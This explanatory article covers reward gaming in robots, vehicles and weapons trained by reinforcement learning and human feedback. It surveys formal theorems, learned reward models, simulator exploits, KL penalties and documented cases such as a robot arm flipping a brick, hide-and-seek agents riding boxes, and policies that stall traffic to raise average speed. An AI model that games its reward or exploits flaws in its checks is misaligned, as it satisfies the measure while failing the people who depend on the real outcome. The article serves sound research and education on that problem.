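# Reward gaming in robots and weapons trained by reinforcement learning and human feedback

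## How robots are trained by reward and by human feedback

In reinforcement learning (RL), a machine learns by trial and error. The machine acts, a program gives the result a numerical score called the reward, and training makes behaviour that earned more reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a neural network fitted to people's judgments of behaviour. In both cases, the reward stands in for what the designers want, the true objective, and a machine can sometimes earn the reward without achieving that objective. Researchers call this reward gaming, reward hacking or specification gaming. The evidence on how much it matters for robots, vehicles and weapons is very uneven, ranging from theorems to flight tests.

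### The training loop

A robot arm that pushes a memory card into a computer motherboard illustrates the parts of RL. Luo, Xu and colleagues trained the arm at the University of California, Berkeley, and described the work in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). At each step the computer receives an observation, which consists of camera images shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels and readings such as the gripper's position and speed. A neural network called the policy turns the observation into an action, here a small shift and rotation of the gripper. The arm moves, and the cycle repeats about ten times a second. One complete run of the task is called a rollout. The reward is 1 when the card is fully in the slot and 0 at every other moment.

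To update the policy, the computer stores the arm's own experience alongside 20 to 30 human demonstrations and draws equally on both. It uses these records to train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward will follow a given action in a given situation. It then adjusts the policy towards actions for which the critic predicts high reward. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected value of the sum of γ^t × r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1. The discount makes earlier success worth more. If γ is 0.98, for example, success at step 48 counts for 0.38 and success at step 83 for 0.19.

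After an hour and a half of this training, the arm inserted the card on every test attempt, in 4.8 seconds on average. A policy that only copied human demonstrations took 8.3 seconds and succeeded 29% of the time. The update rule is not specific to memory cards, and the same procedure with a different reward would train the arm to do something else, so it is very important to get the reward right.

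Luo and colleagues trained their robot on physical hardware, but most robots are trained in simulation. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, estimate that a two-legged robot needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait. On hardware, that would take months of continuous operation, during which the joints would wear, the robot would fall badly, and someone would have to stand by to pick it up. A simulator can run many copies of the robot at once, faster than real time, and a simulated fall damages nothing. It also gives engineers the exact position of every object, which makes rewards easier to compute. Luo and colleagues could train without a simulator largely because a person supplied demonstrations and took over the controls when the arm got stuck.

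Engineers therefore usually train a policy in simulation and then run it on the real robot, a step known as simulation-to-reality transfer. This often goes wrong because simulators tend to treat motors as perfect sources of torque, ignoring delays and voltage limits. Bao and colleagues point out that even small errors in friction or ground stiffness can upset a walking robot. The same mismatch complicates evidence about reward gaming. A trick that depends on a simulator's faulty physics may be impossible on a real robot, which also offers opportunities for gaming that the simulator left out.

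### Why rewards are hard to write

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind much later work on human feedback, gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks for which it is unclear how to write a suitable reward. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and no sensor measures whether a table is clean.

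A reward that accurately matches the objective can also be hard to learn from, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes. If a robot arm earns 1 for a properly scrambled egg and 0 for anything else, the reward matches the objective closely, but an arm that starts with random movements will almost never earn it and so has nothing to learn from. Engineers can add intermediate rewards for gripping the whisk or moving it through the bowl, a technique called reward shaping. This speeds up learning, but the robot may learn to move the whisk without scrambling the egg.

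The oldest approach is to write the reward formula by hand. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a standard formula for a simulated walker, which rewards staying upright and moving forward and subtracts a penalty for motor effort. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives a more elaborate example, a formula that researchers spent two hours writing to make a one-legged simulated robot do a backflip. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with height, with how hard the joints are driving and, slightly, with backward speed, but it has no term for landing. The robot did flip, but the researchers found the motion much less elegant than one they trained from human feedback.

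Language models now write many such formulas, which vary widely in quality. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports one run in which a model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated arm that had to press a button. All eight passed the code checks, but the best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

Formulas are little use when a robot has only camera images to go on, so engineers often train a success detector, a network that classifies images as success or failure, and use its output as the reward. Luo and colleagues typically gathered about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which took roughly five minutes, and obtained detectors with more than 95% accuracy. Such detectors are still in use. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained an arm at the chipmaker NVIDIA with a reward of 1 whenever the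 detector's score exceeded 0.85.

An accuracy of 95% on images that people collected does not guarantee the same accuracy during training, when the policy produces images of its own. Any image that the detector wrongly scores as success (a false positive) earns full reward, and training then makes the behaviour that led to it more common. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, lets engineers counter this by adding every state the policy visits to the detector's training data, labelled as failure, and retraining the detector after each round.

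### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues instead trained a reward model, a neural network that supplies the reward, using only people's comparisons of video clips. People who cannot write a formula for a backflip can usually tell which of two attempts looks more like one, and the researchers found that people compared clips more consistently than they gave absolute scores.

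The procedure starts with a policy that acts more or less at random in a simulator. The computer cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and shows a person two at a time. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared, in which case the computer discards the pair. The researchers trained several reward models at once and chose the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

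The next job is to turn choices into scores. The reward model assigns a predicted reward to every step of a clip. Call the totals for two clips R_A and R_B. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 converts them into the probability that a person will prefer clip A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Only the difference between the totals matters. If it is zero the probability is one half, and as it grows the probability approaches 1.

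For example, a reward model might give clip A a total of 1.2 and clip B a total of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability is 0.73 that the person prefers A and 0.27 that they prefer B. The penalty for a prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chooses B, the penalty is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, compared with 0.31 if they choose A. After a choice of B, fitting adjusts the network to reduce the penalty by lowering A's total and raising B's. If the totals move to 0.6 and 0.8, the probability of B rises to 0.55 and the penalty falls to 0.60. The computer does this across all the comparisons collected so far, so one choice shifts the scores of many similar clips.

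People also misclick, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. The model therefore never gives either choice a probability below 5%. Without an allowance like this, a single careless answer about an obvious pair could change the scores a lot.

Once there is a reward model, the policy trains on its predicted rewards through ordinary RL, as it would on rewards from a formula. Meanwhile, the computer keeps sending new clips to the person and refitting the reward model. This repetition is essential because early clips show a robot flailing on the ground, and a reward model fitted only to those has no sound basis for scoring a half-completed flip. DeepMind, which ran the project with OpenAI, explains in *Learning through human feedback* that when feedback stops early, the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations nobody has commented on, and can set them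 too high. In the video game Pong, this produced a policy that kept the ball going back and forth without trying to win the point.

Christiano and colleagues trained the backflip with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. On eight standard simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as RL with the real reward function. But the method relies on the person seeing what happened. In one experiment, evaluators approved when a simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object.

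### Robot reward models in 2026

Fitting a new reward model for each task is laborious, so robot researchers have been moving to general ones. Most build on vision-language models, networks trained on large collections of images and text. The reward model receives a video of the robot and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and judges the robot's performance. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, count 114 methods that use such broadly trained models to judge robots. The judgments take different forms. *RoboJev* (2026) reports success or failure, RoboReward gives a grade from 1 to 5, and Robometer combines estimates of progress and success with a preference between attempts.

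Liang and colleagues also tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best evaluators' final scores were good enough to sort whole attempts into better and worse. Moment-by-moment scores were weaker and tended to rise during an attempt whether or not the robot was making progress. No evaluator gave a warning when the camera had missed the decisive view. Scoring errors are a much bigger problem when training a policy than when sorting finished videos, because training changes the policy in whatever direction the score rewards.

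### What counts as reward gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the phenomenon as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In an example from *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might push everything under the table. The definition does not require the robot to intend anything. The mistake is in the specification, since the learning algorithm has worked as it should.

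The definition depends on what the designers intended, so some cases are unclear. A robot arm that tosses parts into a bin instead of carrying them may have found a loophole or a better method. Krakovna and colleagues accept that there is no objective way to separate unwelcome solutions from welcome surprises.

Many robot failures are not reward gaming. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a gripper that closes without securing a cup, perhaps because the position estimate was out of date or the command came late. If the reward for that attempt is zero, the reward is correct and the robot has just performed the task badly.

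Failure in unfamiliar conditions is easier to mistake for gaming, because the behaviour can look just as skilful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a video game agent only for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish such cases from specification gaming because the reward was correct. The agent earned nothing by running past the coin, whereas an agent that games its reward keeps scoring well.

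An enemy can also deceive a machine on purpose, for instance by putting out decoy vehicles that a drone's camera registers as real. This attacks the sensor, or the policy that uses it, and can succeed however good the training reward was. A success detector can be fooled in a similar way without an adversary, because the training process reinforces whatever scores well.

In principle, one can tell these cases apart by computing the reward for the run that went wrong. A high reward despite a failed objective points to gaming. In practice, the causes can combine. With a learned reward model, two of them combine when the model scores unfamiliar behaviour wrongly and the policy then trains on those scores. The check also requires access to the reward function, which people outside a military programme may not have.

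### The concern about weapons

Military interest in RL owes much to its record in games. *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems* (Bunch, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, notes that RL systems have beaten world experts, which raises the question of whether they could outperform people in defence applications, and that the risks are unclear. Reward gaming is a concern because a weapon's true objective includes much that is hard to score, such as sparing civilians and holding fire when in doubt, and training may sacrifice whatever the reward omits or measures badly. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) gives an invented example in which commanders task a system with reducing the enemy's presence, measured by the sound of gunfire, and it begins to attack other sources of loud noise, including building sites and fireworks.

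## What theory says about optimising an imperfect reward

Researchers have proved that, for a broad class of problems, hardly any imperfect reward is safe to optimise, if "safe" means that raising the reward can never make the results worse. This standard is very strict, and later work uses looser ones that are closer to what happens in training.

### When a reward can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take two policies, A and B, and work out the expected total reward of each one twice, once with the reward used in training (the proxy) and once with a reward that captures the true objective exactly. The proxy can be gamed if, for some pair of policies,

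J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) < J_true(B)

where J is the expected total. Training moves the policy towards higher proxy reward, so a step from B to A would count as progress and would make the results worse. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward, whatever route the training takes.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about all three equally, so the true reward is 1 per clean room. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms can be gamed. Under it, cleaning only the attic earns 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

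Now suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen. There are no reversals among the eight possible combinations of rooms to clean, because whenever one combination earns more than another under the proxy, it contains at least as many rooms. Omitting details from a reward is therefore sometimes harmless. Roughly, the omitted details together must matter no more than any single included detail.

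Ignoring differences in importance can be harmless too, but a small change in the owner's values can make it unsafe. If the owner values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 per room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is unsafe because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 to the owner) than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

All of this assumes that the robot makes a definite choice of rooms, but many RL policies are stochastic, meaning they give each action a probability and draw one at random. With the proxy that omits only the kitchen, suppose policy A always cleans the attic, while policy B cleans the bedroom and kitchen 80% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The proxy reward averages 1 for A and 0.8 for B, but the true reward averages 1 for A and 1.6 for B. A proxy that was safe for definite choices can therefore be gamed once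 the robot randomises.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, switching to a policy that scores higher on a proxy can lower the true reward unless the proxy is trivial (it gives every policy the same total) or equivalent to the true reward (it ranks every pair of policies the same way).

Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Suppose a robot cleans the attic, bedroom and kitchen with probabilities a, b and k. The true reward is a + b + k and the proxy is a + b. If a falls by 0.1 and k rises by 0.2, the proxy falls by 0.1 while the true reward rises by 0.1. A change like this is possible whenever the two rewards rank policies differently, as long as the policy can shift its probabilities slightly in every direction.

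The theorem also holds for the set of policies whose reward is within any fixed margin of the best possible, so assuming that a competent training algorithm will produce only good policies does not avoid the problem. It also holds for policies that are almost, but not quite, deterministic.

### What the theorem leaves open

The result depends on being able to vary the policy continuously. For almost any finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is some imperfect proxy that nobody can game. The cleaning robot, with its eight definite choices, is one example. A machine that picks from a fixed set of manoeuvres might be another, though the theorem only guarantees that a safe proxy exists, and the engineers may have written a different one. The guarantee does not cover a neural network whose probabilities can be adjusted continuously.

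The definition also does not account for how much optimisation takes place. It requires only that a bad pair of policies exists, even if training never comes near it. Skalse and colleagues concede that this arguably makes their definition too strict. It counts a reversal of any size, and it counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find and which would do little harm. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They conclude that engineers should prevent gaming by limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and should validate a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

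Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, think the condition is too restrictive to describe real proxies, and they propose one that starts from a base policy, such as ordinary driving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Gaming occurs if optimising that proxy yields less true reward than the base policy did.

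In one traffic simulation, the true objective is short commutes and the proxy is average vehicle speed. Under the base policy, a standard model of human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Optimising speed with RL broke this correlation and pushed the true reward below that of the base policy. Engineers seem to choose rewards in a similar way, since they usually picture normal behaviour and pick something that tracks success within it.

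### Accurate on the data, wrong in use

Learned reward models, like the success detectors described earlier, can be accurate on recorded behaviour but wrong about what the policy does during training. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) found that low prediction error need not mean low regret after optimisation, according to the summary in *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable policy. Fluri and colleagues divide it by the gap between the best and worst policies, so 0 is the best result and 1 the worst, as explained in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026).

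In an invented example, the reward model's error can be tiny while the regret is as large as possible. A robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. In one of 1,000 recorded rollouts, the arm holds the cup in front of the shelf, and from the camera's position the cup appears to be on it. The reward model scores this rollout 1 instead of 0 and scores the other 999 correctly, so its average error is 0.001.

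Holding the cup in front of the shelf is quicker than placing it, so training with discounting favours the trick. The resulting policy holds the cup there every time, even though the mistake made up only one-thousandth of the data. It earns full predicted reward but never places a cup, so its regret is 1.

A mathematical bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the reward model's error on its own training data from an amplification factor that grows as the policy's behaviour moves away from that data. In the cup example, the trick has become 1,000 times as common, so an average error of 0.001 can grow to 1.

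Low average error is sufficient when the data include enough examples of every behaviour available to the robot. By the same arithmetic, if each behaviour made up at least 1% of the data, an average error of 0.001 would leave none misjudged by more than 0.1, and choosing the best-scoring one could lose at most 0.1 of true reward. But no practical dataset covers everything a robot arm can do.

Engineers can reduce the problem by refitting the reward model on fresh comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a cheaper method, which reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to those that resemble the policy's current behaviour. The method improved results for language models that summarise text and hold conversations, but reweighting can't help with behaviour that the old data doesn't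 contain.

### Errors in the simulator

A robot trained in simulation can go wrong in much the same way even with a perfect reward, because the simulator is also an approximation. It takes a situation and an action and returns the next situation, as does a world model, a neural network that has learned to predict what will happen next. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University, adapts the definition of a gameable reward to these models by keeping the reward fixed and comparing simulation with reality. The simulator is exploitable if some policy A earns more reward than some policy B in simulation but less in reality.

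Suppose the reward for a walking robot is the distance it covers in ten seconds, which is exactly what its designers want. In a simulator with too much friction, a fast gait covers 15 metres and a careful one covers 10. On a real floor, the fast gait slips and averages 6 metres, while the careful one covers 9. Training in the simulator selects the fast gait, even though the careful one would take the robot farther on a real floor.

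An exploitable simulator is provably as hard to avoid as a gameable reward. If the policy has room to shift its probabilities in every direction, and policies rank differently in a simulator than in reality, the simulator is exploitable unless all policies do equally well in the simulator or all do equally well in reality. As with gameable rewards, considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help.

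The proof needed a new method because expected reward is a weighted sum of the rewards but depends on the physics in a more complicated way. An error at one step changes every situation that follows. The new method compares slopes, meaning how expected reward responds to small changes in a policy. The simulator is exploitable if some small change to a policy improves the result in simulation but worsens it in reality. If no such change exists for any policy, simulation and reality must rank all policies the same way.

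They also derived a guarantee for simulators that are close to reality. Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for the next state, so that 0 means a perfect simulator and 1 a completely wrong one. Let the effective horizon be h = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. It measures roughly how many steps ahead the reward still matters. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, simulation and reality cannot rank two policies in opposite orders by more than this amount on both sides:

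h − h / (1 + (h − 1) × δ)

If δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps and the bound is 0.83, about 8% of the maximum total reward of 10. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps and the bound is 49.7 out of 100. For a robot that acts ten times a second, 100 steps is only ten seconds. A simulator that is 99% right at every step can therefore still give a badly wrong comparison of two policies over ten seconds. These are worst cases, and a typical simulator may do far better.

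This guarantee would be hard to apply to a physical robot. The theorem covers worlds with finitely many states, and δ treats two states as completely different even if they differ only by a millimetre in the position of a foot. A very good physics simulator could therefore score badly on δ.

The theorem complicates the test for gaming described earlier, which is to compute the reward for the failed run. If a walking robot has exploited its simulator, it gets a low reward in the real world, as it would in an ordinary failure. The sign of exploitation is that the same policy gets a much higher reward in simulation.

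### What a KL penalty does

Optimisation turns small errors into large ones, so an obvious response is to limit it. Engineers who fine-tune an existing policy often subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's rollouts. The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed and grows as the policy concentrates on rollouts that used to be rare. A small β penalises these changes less and so allows harder optimisation.

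Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under this penalty has a simple formula. Write p(x) for the old probability of a rollout x, q(x) for the new probability and r(x) for its reward. Training looks for the q that maximises

Σ q(x) r(x) − β Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) )

The reward r(x) equals β ln(exp(r(x)/β)), so both sums fit under one logarithm:

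−β Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / ( p(x) exp(r(x)/β) ) )

The quantities p(x) exp(r(x)/β) do not add up to 1. Call their total Z and divide by it, which gives a proper set of probabilities, q*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. The objective then becomes

β ln Z − β KL(q, q*)

The term β ln Z is the same for every q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q and q* are identical, so the best q is q*. Under q*, each rollout's probability is its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the old policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

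As an example of what the formula implies, suppose a robot has to pick up a red crate standing next to a blue one. Before fine-tuning, it picks up the red crate in 20% of rollouts and the blue crate in 10%, and fails in some other way in the remaining 70%. The reward model scores these outcomes 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Picking up the blue crate scores well because the robot does nearly everything right but chooses the wrong crate.

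With β = 0.5, the multipliers are exp(1.8) = 6.05, exp(1.6) = 4.95 and exp(0.2) = 1.22. Multiplying them by the old probabilities gives 1.21, 0.50 and 0.85, which add up to 2.56. Dividing each product by that total gives new probabilities of about 47%, 19% and 33%. The table shows the same calculation for other values of β and for a reward model that swaps the scores of the two crates.

| Score for red / blue crate | β | Red crate (success) | Blue crate (wrong target) | Other failure |
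|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.5 | 47% | 19% | 33% |
| 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.2 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.9 / 0.8 | 0.1 | 84% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.5 | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.2 | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.1 | 42% | 58% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 / 0.9 | 0.05 | 21% | 79% | under 0.1% |

At β = 0.5 with the original scores, the success rate more than doubles, but the rate of picking up the wrong crate nearly doubles too. Both outcomes become more common at the expense of the other failures, which score much lower. The reward model has ranked the outcomes correctly, and an engineer watching only the success rate would see a clear improvement.

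In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a study of chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed that gentle optimisation generally makes a behaviour more common if its average reward is higher than that of the alternatives. Here the average over all rollouts starts at 0.33, and picking up the blue crate scores 0.8.

Harder optimisation raises that average. At β = 0.2 it is 0.84, so picking up the blue crate now scores below average and its probability starts to fall. At β = 0.1 the success rate is 84% and the rate of wrong crates has fallen to 16%, still higher than before fine-tuning. When the reward model ranks the outcomes correctly, a weaker penalty therefore eventually helps, but stopping at β = 0.2 out of caution gives the highest rate of wrong crates in that part of the table.

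With the two scores swapped, success climbs to 52%, then falls to 42% and 21% as the penalty weakens, while the robot chooses the wrong crate 58% and then 79% of the time. This pattern, in which the true objective improves for a while and then gets worse, is called over-optimisation. At β = 0.5 the two reward models produce fairly similar success rates, 47% and 40%, so a short or gentle training run might not reveal which model has the faulty ranking.

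The example gives every rollout of one kind the same score. In practice scores vary, and a few extreme ones can dominate under hard optimisation. Suppose that, with the original scores, one rollout in 1,000 before optimisation is a failure that the reward model wrongly scores 1.0. After optimisation, that failure makes up about 1% of rollouts at β = 0.1 and over 40% at β = 0.02. A false positive this rare would hardly affect the reward model's measured accuracy, as with the cup in front of the shelf.

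The formula describes an ideal optimum that real training only approximates. A robot can't freely choose among rollouts, because it doesn't control whether a crate slips. Fine-tuning can also create behaviour that the old policy never produced, and the formula gives such behaviour zero probability. Even so, Luo and colleagues were able to test the formula's predictions in the *CRITICHACK* experiments, using a robot told to open a particular drawer.

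In RLHF, the penalty usually compares the probabilities of individual actions under the base and new policies. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it should instead compare the situations the two policies reach, because small changes in actions can lead to very different situations. They prove that a large enough penalty of this kind guarantees an improvement in true reward over the base policy. The penalty can be smaller when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward, but engineers usually can't measure that correlation directly. In every environment they tried, penalising differences in situations gave better true reward than penalising differences in actions.

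### From possible to likely

A theorem can prove that some policy games a given reward, but not how often training will find such a policy, because that depends on the starting policy, the environment, the algorithm and the length of training.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a proxy harder eventually lowers the true reward, though only in toy problems. They generated many small environments, such as grids with up to 14 squares on a side, and paired each true reward with a series of proxies that differed from it by varying amounts. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, even though practically all of the proxies could be gamed by the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, since they were neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

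The proofs don't show how bad the result would be either. Marklund and colleagues point out that a gameable reward may still produce a useful policy. A robot trained to clean only the attic neglects two rooms that the owner cares about, but the house is cleaner than it would be without the robot. They suggest comparing a machine's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it, and they call results "catastrophic" only when they are far worse than that. A robot that knocks over a vase has done harm by this standard, but the harm isn't catastrophic.

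The 19.3% figure does not carry over to robots or weapons either. It depends on which environments the researchers generated and how much their proxy rewards differed from the true reward, and nobody has a comparable sample of real machines and the rewards engineers write for them.

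## Simulated robots and vehicles that gamed hand-written rewards

The best-known cases of reward gaming come from simulations, most of them built before 2020. The algorithms have changed since, but the reward formulas are public, so readers can see the exact flaw in each one.

### Rewards for part of a task

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind gave a simulated robot arm 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, so they added intermediate rewards. The arm earned 0.125 when its fingertips were close to the first brick, 0.25 when that brick was at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 when the bricks were stacked.

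The researchers assumed that a brick could be 3 cm up only if the arm was holding it. But in one version, the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as the underside. Turning the brick over raised its underside without the arm grasping it, so the arm flipped the brick and collected the 0.25 reward. Krakovna and colleagues originally wrote that the reward grew with height, but one of them later corrected this to a fixed amount. The arm would therefore have gained nothing extra from the harder job of stacking the upturned brick on the other one.

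An obvious fix is to add conditions, though it is easy to forget one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the brick's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the other brick. Popov and colleagues avoided intermediate rewards altogether by starting each practice attempt at a random point along a successful run. The arm then came across finished stacks often enough to learn from the final reward alone. This method needs a person or an already trained policy to supply the successful runs.

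In a simpler case from 2016, a boat in the racing game CoastRunners earned points for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to circle through the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

There is a safe way to add intermediate rewards, known as potential-based shaping. Engineers give every situation a number Φ, such as the percentage of the course completed, and pay the following amount at each step:

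γ × Φ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 1. A boat that moves from 40% to 50% of the course gets a reward of 10 and loses 10 if it goes back, so circling back to the same point adds nothing to its total. Rewards of this form don't change which policy is best, but they can't correct a mistake in the reward for the final result.

### Faults in the physics engine

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). At each step the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena.

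After 380 million games, the seekers learned a strategy the researchers had not foreseen. A seeker climbed a locked ramp, stepped onto a box, gripped it and rode it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let players push themselves in any direction even when they weren't touching the ground, and a gripped box moved with the player. A real robot could not do this, since its wheels or feet would have only the box to push against. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before building their shelter, although teams of one or two often ran out of time.

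Unlike flipping a brick, riding a box exploited a flaw in the simulated physics rather than in the reward, because the seekers really did find the hiders. It is therefore an example of the exploitable simulators described earlier. Another trick did exploit the reward. According to the technology site Packt Hub, hiders occasionally picked up a box and ran away with it endlessly when nothing penalised leaving the play area. Baker and colleagues deducted 10 points from players who went too far outside an 18-metre square.

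An older military example comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collected stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. These programs generate many designs, keep the ones that score best and copy them with random changes. The score has the same role as a reward in RL, although evolutionary algorithms are a different method.

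In 1997 the researcher Feldt used such an algorithm to design control software for the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The score favoured low forces on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected slow progress, but almost at once the algorithm produced nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. In the simulator, numbers too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero. Software that braked with enormous force, which would be dangerous on a real carrier, could therefore register a force of zero and earn a perfect score.

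Researchers usually fix this kind of fault by changing the simulator. In another of the stories, simulated soft-bodied robots evolved to be very small, because the program calculated the motion of small bodies in longer time steps. Between steps, their lowest parts sank into the ground. The program then pushed them out again, which gave the robots free energy to drift along. The researchers set a larger minimum size, added damping on contact with the ground and changed how the program chose its time steps.

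### What the anecdotes leave out

Stories like these can prove that gaming happens, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by 2020. Neither collection includes a count of the projects in which nothing odd happened.

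There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers tend to treat a gamed reward as a bug, fix it and leave it out of the paper. Popov and colleagues mention the flipped brick in only part of one sentence. People who do this work seem to think gaming is common. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* remarks that agents "quite often" exploit the environment or the physics engine in unintended ways, though this is an impression rather than a measured rate.

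### Does gaming get worse with capability?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote nine faulty rewards, trained policies on them and scored the results against a separate true objective. The rewards covered four simulations: road traffic, epidemic management, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river. Some rewards gave the right factors the wrong weights. Others substituted a different factor or measured only part of the scene.

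The researchers varied capability mainly by changing the size of the neural networks. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They also varied the length of training, how finely a car could adjust its acceleration, and how many people in the epidemic were tested for infection.

Larger networks generally earned more of the faulty reward, but for five of the nine rewards they did worse on the true objective. In four of those five cases, performance on the true objective fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size, and the policy's behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call these sudden shifts phase transitions.

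In the clearest case, a motorway junction, the true objective was a short average commute, but the reward was high average speed. Policies with small networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other drivers a little, but those with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If it stays put and the others continue at 25, the average is 500/21, or about 23.8. The reward is therefore higher when the waiting car never merges.

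Four of the nine rewards did no such harm. In one version of Riverraid, the plane earned reward for surviving without shooting. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the game, which was the true objective. Even so, some policies found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting. Training time also mattered. A Riverraid reward that penalized jerky flying too lightly caused no trouble as networks grew, but with longer training the true score rose at first and then fell.

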